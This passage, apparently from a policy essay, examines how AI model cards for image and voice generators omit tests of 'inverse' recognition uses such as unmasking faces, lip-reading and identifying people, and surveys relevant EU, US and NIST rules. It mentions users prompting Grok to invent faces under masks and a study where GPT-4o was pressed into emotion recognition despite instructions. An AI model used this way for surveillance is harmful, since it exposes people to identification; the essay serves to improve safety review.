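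For version 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests written for language models. Testers told the generator to draw a picture containing its written reasoning and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither of the two models in that release reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biology or cybersecurity, but the company kept the extra biological safeguards as a precaution.

This is the prompting route. The same set-up could measure attribute inference with little extra work:

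1. Upload a photograph of a volunteer whose age the testers know.
2. Ask for a picture with the person's estimated age written on it.
3. Have a program read the number and compare it with the true age.
4. Repeat the test with the person cut out of the photograph, to see how much of the answer came from the background.

The testers would also have to separate what the generator recognizes from what the software around it looks up. The slower mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web and use other tools while it works on a picture. If it wrote the right name under a photograph, it might have recognized the face, or it might have looked up a clue in the background. Running the test with search turned off would help distinguish the two. A user would get the name either way, so the review should report the results both with and without search.

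Outside researchers have measured part of what the OpenAI cards leave out. Di and colleagues' results show that an ordinary user could get useful depth measurements from GPT-Image-2, the generator behind ChatGPT Images 2.0.

A new version can also add possible inverse uses. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) announces the ability to make short animations. A reviewer should ask whether the lips of an animated portrait can follow a sentence in the prompt. If they can, a user could collect animations together with their sentences and try to train a lip-reading model on them, which was not possible with still pictures. A reviewer should also check whether the tests in OpenAI's separate card for Images 2.6 cover animations as well as still pictures.

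### Gemini 3 Pro Image

The clearest gap between a card and later findings concerns Gemini 3 Pro Image, also called Nano Banana Pro. When Google released it in November 2025, its card reported comparisons with up to four other generators on 16 kinds of task, including editing charts, drawing infographics and changing the style of a picture. People compared the results, and Google DeepMind converted their preferences into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. The new generator had the highest score on all 16 kinds of task.

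On editing characters, for example, the new generator scored 1,176 and its predecessor scored 1,075. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer the new generator's picture about 64% of the time. Such a score is weak evidence of how accurately the generator interprets a photograph. To change one person's coat, the generator has to work out where the coat ends, but a judge may not notice an error of a few pixels.

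In the card, Google DeepMind also warns that the generator occasionally confuses left and right and is "still limited" in 3D reasoning, but it gives no measurements of either weakness. Both warnings appear in a list of ways the pictures could improve.

The safety section lists six kinds of content that the generator should not produce:

- sexual abuse of children
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide
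- harassment
- sexually explicit material
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

All six rules concern what a picture contains. A flat map showing where each person in a crowd is standing would break none of them, even if somebody used it to follow a protester. An invented face might count as harassment if the user's intention was obvious, but most users asking to remove a mask would not state their intention.

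The parent model's card has some of the missing information. Gemini 3 Pro accepts pictures, sound and video and answers in text, so a user can ask it about a photograph. Google tested the model's abilities on several benchmarks, some of which require it to understand more than text. It also ran an automated safety test of the model's answers about pictures, but this measured compliance with the same six policies. The score differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.1%, which Google DeepMind describes as not egregious.

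Specialist red teams from outside the development team also looked for problems beyond the six policies and found nothing egregious. The card does not list those problems, so the red teams may have asked the model to identify people or guess where a photograph was taken. The tests for severe risks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. A model could be very good at recognizing people without scoring higher on any of these tests. The card's summary of prohibited uses does not name surveillance or identification, although its ban on illegal and harmful activities could cover both.

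Five months later, Gabeur and colleagues tuned this generator into Vision Banana. Google had described the generator as limited in 3D reasoning, but the tuned model rivaled specialist tools that had not trained on the benchmarks' data at estimating distances.

The earlier warning may have been correct, and the generator may still have confused left and right when Google's researchers began to tune it. But placing objects sensibly in a new scene is a different task from measuring a scene in a photograph, and the tuned version had practiced measuring. A release reviewer who took the warning as evidence that the model couldn't measure distances would have been badly mistaken. A list of weaknesses describes how a product falls short of its intended use, so it can't replace a test of what else the product can do.

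Google could have found some of this ability before release with prompts alone, as Di and colleagues later did. The full test requires extra training, which only Google could do.

That restriction also limits the harm from the omission, and finding the edges of a chair does not threaten anyone's privacy. The lack of a result for hidden faces matters more, because anyone with access to the editing interface can upload a photograph of a masked person and ask to see the face. The card does not report how often Gemini 3 Pro Image would produce a face in response, or how convincing it would look.

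In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana 2, with a card that repeats the six policies and the warning about 3D reasoning. For severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model in the same family, and reasoned that the image generator was unlikely to be more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for knowledge about weapons, because the stronger language model probably knows at least as much. It doesn't work as well for recognition, because a new kind of output allows new uses, such as marking the exact pixels a person occupies instead of describing in text where they are standing.

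## Why release reviews leave inverse uses out

Most of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cards contain no test of recognition, and the companies don't explain why in the cards. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what the companies did test, the rules they work under, and research on how well scientists foresee misuse. It also has to account for the fact that OpenAI did test whether GPT-4o would name a speaker.

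### Harmful outputs and severe risks

Both companies sort harms by what a model produces, and a depth map or a transcript doesn't fit any of their categories of forbidden output. A tester who starts from these categories will write requests for forbidden pictures, and the four image cards mostly describe such requests. This explanation is well supported but incomplete.

However, a company can write a policy against inferences as well as outputs, as OpenAI did when it barred GPT-4o from identifying people by voice. Sorting harms by output explains how testers apply a policy that omits recognition, but not why the policy omits it.

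Severe-risk frameworks determine which abilities get the most expensive tests, and they are similar across companies and governments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which is draft US guidance, gives cyberattacks and the same kinds of weapons as examples, along with sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent.

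These lists explain why recognition gets none of the most expensive tests, but not why the cheaper ones omit it too. Both companies already test for harms outside the severe-risk lists, such as harassment or emotional reliance. Signatories to the EU code are also supposed to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could add mass identification without waiting for a new version of the code.

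### Benchmarks, parent models and later conversions

Developers mostly measure what they advertise, such as the drawing and editing tasks in the Gemini 3 Pro Image model card. Benchmarks can also measure recognition without counting it as a risk. A study by He and colleagues found that many open benchmarks for audio models give higher scores for identifying a speaker's sex, age or emotion, and often include no safety tests. Companies with closed models do test for such risks but often don't publish the tests, so other developers can't rerun them. An open-source team may therefore report accurate guesses about speakers' ages purely as an achievement.

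The best-documented explanation is that a derived model inherits its parent's review. Google DeepMind describes relying on the parent's review for both of its image generators. But the Gemini 3 Pro card lists no recognition test either, so the image generator derived from that model inherited an existing gap.

Reviewers also can't report what others discover later. Gabeur and colleagues tuned Nano Banana Pro five months after its release, and outsiders converted open-weight generators later still. But the two papers that turned image generators into classifiers appeared in March 2023, 17 months before the earliest of the seven reviews. Users can also prompt a generator without converting it, as Grok users did when they asked it to remove masks. Later conversions therefore explain only why a review lacks results for a tuned model, not why it lacks results from prompts.

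A recognizer trained on generated data is especially easy to miss because it contains no part of the reviewed model, but there is little evidence that this influenced the published reviews. None of the seven cards covers a dedicated talking-face generator, and neither company mentions considering that generated data could be used to train a recognizer.

### Rules on biometrics and misuse

A developer might still test a generative model for recognition if a rule required it. But biometrics rules mostly apply to finished recognition tools and their users, and rules for generative models focus on other risks.

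| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Generator | Converted tool | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans on some biometric uses | In force since February 2025 | Only if the developer supplies it for a banned use | Yes | Yes, except for personal use |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk biometric systems | Start on December 2, 2027 | Only if the developer intends such a use | Yes | Yes, except for personal use |
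| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | Rarely | No |
| EU data protection law on biometric data | In force since 2018 | Only for data the developer handles | Only for data its maker handles | Yes, except for personal use |
| NIST misuse guidance | Voluntary draft | Yes, for large general-purpose models | Partly | Only invites reports of misuse |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, four of which involve recognition:

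- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- recognizing emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates the emotion ban with call centers that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger. The newest ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who did not consent. It applies directly to generators because it concerns what they produce.

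The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that added this ban, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The rules for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028, later than the biometric duties.

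The high-risk duties cover three biometric uses: remote identification, categorization by sensitive or protected characteristics, and emotion recognition. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording, which excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Lip-reading doesn't seem to fit any of the three, because it recovers words rather than an identity, a characteristic or an emotion. An invented face for a masked agent also fits poorly, because it doesn't identify anyone.

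Suppose a company turns a voice cloner into a program that names public figures in a television archive. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives nearly this use as an example of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose. The cloner's developer has no provider's duties for the new program, but it must still cooperate and supply information. The Act removes that obligation if the developer clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The developer may therefore get more protection from putting this restriction in its terms of use than from testing whether the cloner can recognize people.

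This arrangement depends on knowing a system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that this is hard to discern for general-purpose AI. The German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband argued for a broad reading in its *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), one that would count chatbots as high-risk if they infer users' emotions from biometric data.

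Developers of general-purpose models may also struggle to prevent a banned use. In a simulated law office, He and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to refuse requests to recognize emotions at work, while the user pressed for an answer. The model refused for only 43.1% of 174 voice clips, but it always refused when it received just the transcript.

People who convert a general-purpose model seldom take on its original developer's duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold for these duties at one-third of the original model's training computation. Jadon and colleagues' conversion of FLUX.2 Klein took about 1,200 processor-hours, or 4 × 10²¹ operations at 10¹⁵ per second. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used at least 10²³ operations, and a third of that minimum is almost eight times what the conversion used.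 Training a lip-reading model from scratch on generated clips doesn't modify the generator, so the threshold doesn't apply.

Data protection law applies to whoever decides why and how to process the data. Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts the processing of biometric data when the purpose is to identify a particular person. An ordinary photograph isn't automatically biometric data, but it can become so when somebody runs it through face recognition. The model's developer is responsible for the biometric data it handles itself, and a company that later uses the model on strangers is responsible for those strangers' data.

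Illinois requires written consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint, and it allows individuals to sue. He and colleagues say it is unclear whether the numbers inside a voice model count as voiceprints. They also describe a case that Facebook won, in which the court was reluctant to make the company seek consent from everyone in uploaded photographs. The Illinois law excludes writing samples, so it doesn't cover a language model that identifies someone from their writing.

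NIST's draft comes closest to requiring the right kind of review. It recommends that before training a model, developers list who might misuse it, what steps the misuse would involve and how the model would help. They should then test the relevant abilities using adjusted prompts and fine-tuning. The draft also suggests letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions, which could reveal uses that nobody had listed.

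The NIST draft covers only deliberate harm to public safety or national security, and only from broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters. It leaves out smaller, specialized models, though it acknowledges that people can misuse those too. A lip animator would normally fall outside it. The practices are also voluntary, as NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) states. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them five days after the draft's release.

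### How well researchers foresee misuse

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analyzed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". Among theory papers the share was 25%, and among applications papers 2%.

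Among the application papers, statements averaged 166 words in computer vision papers and 340 in language papers. The 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper accounts for much of that difference. Without it, the language average was 223.

The word "surveillance" appeared 79 times, so at most 79 statements, or about 4%, used it. "Privacy" appeared 403 times. Statements averaged 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative". These are crude measures, since an author can describe a way of watching people without using "surveillance" or "privacy".

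In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme. They found privacy in 58 (19.3%), though some authors mentioned it because their work would protect it. Another 18 (6%) discussed effects on the media, especially misinformation and fake images or video. In 27 (9%), authors indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical.

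Some authors foresaw that their methods could help identify individuals or spread surveillance. But the generative-model researchers whom Nanayakkara and colleagues quote on misuse worried about fake news, impersonation and deepfakes. These examples are too few to describe the whole field, though they match the image cards' focus on harmful outputs.

In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most spent less than two hours on their statements. The conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Neither study compared the predictions with what happened later, so both measure what authors chose to write rather than how well authors could foresee misuse.

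Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues used patents to trace how computer vision research was later used. Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release in Japanese and English, summarizes their study in *Nature*. They analyzed more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, a major computer vision conference, from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

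CVPR published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so the fivefold rise doesn't show that a larger share of the research led to surveillance. A company may also never build what it patents, and "data about people" covers much more than identity. The study still shows that surveillance is a common enough use of this research for a reviewer to expect it.

The group also found that papers often use ambiguous language, such as calling people "objects". A developer can therefore report that a model has become better at finding people without using a word that would alert a privacy reviewer.

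### Oversight or judgment

Reviewers may instead have thought of these uses and decided that the added risk was too small to test, because specialist tools already exist. Some NeurIPS statements contain this reasoning. One team in the sample wrote that its method improved existing capabilities without introducing "a radical new capability", and so was unlikely to facilitate misuse. In its draft, NIST also tells developers to consider the tools that malicious users already have.

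It would be reasonable not to test how well a model measures distances or outlines furniture. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar judgments about other risks and explained them in their cards, as OpenAI did when it skipped a test of GPT-Live. But the cards contain no such explanation for recognition.

A judgment that the risk was small is harder to defend for covered faces, because news outlets had already reported on Grok's invented faces and the harassment of uninvolved men when OpenAI published its ChatGPT Images 2.0 card in April 2026. A reviewer who had considered the problem would have had good reason to publish even a reassuring result. Reviewers seem more likely to have overlooked lip-reading, where someone trains the recognizer later as a separate model. Both are inferences, and a company could have overlooked one use and deliberately dismissed another.

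Several kinds of evidence would help separate oversight from judgment:

- A dated list of the threats that reviewers considered. NIST's draft recommends keeping one, along with an explanation of how the developer chose the entries. An entry for unmasking that compares the generator with existing tools would indicate judgment, while a list without one would suggest oversight.
- Unpublished test results. If a company had measured recognition before release, the gap would be in its reporting and not in its testing.
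- The choice of tests across many models. If developers were judging added risk, they would test most where existing tools are poor. If they were overlooking inverse uses, their tests would follow the advertised features whatever tools already existed.
- An experiment with reviewers. Half would receive a description of a generator, and the other half would also reverse its inputs and outputs. Both groups would list possible misuses and rate them. If only the second group found serious recognition uses, that would suggest oversight. If both groups found them and rated them as minor, omissions in real reviews would more likely be deliberate.

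### Why voice reviews went further

The contrast between voice and image reviews is based on two voice cards from one company, so any explanation is tentative. The most likely one is that naming a speaker isn't really an inverse use of GPT-4o. The model accepts speech and answers questions, so a tester only has to ask who is talking, whereas someone testing an image generator has to think of making it draw the answer.

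GPT-4V fits this explanation, because it also answered questions about its input and OpenAI anticipated that it could identify people. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't fit, because it accepts pictures and sound and answers in text, yet its model card lists no recognition test. Differences between the companies may therefore matter as much as differences between voices and pictures.

The switch from transcripts to end-to-end audio models may also have drawn attention to the risk by giving reviewers an obvious reason to ask what the sound of a voice revealed. They had another reason when GPT-4o occasionally imitated users' voices during testing.

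He and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the information it needs. This can be simple for voice, since an assistant that carries out spoken commands may need only a transcript. Pictures are harder to reduce this way because a written description often loses details that the user needs. Partial measures are possible, however. He and colleagues cite a report that software blurred faces before GPT-4V received the pictures.

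Biometric law alone probably doesn't explain why the voice models were tested more than the image generators. Illinois regulates scans of face geometry as well as voiceprints, and many lawsuits under its law concern face recognition. If legal risk had been the main reason for testing, the image generators should have received at least as much attention.
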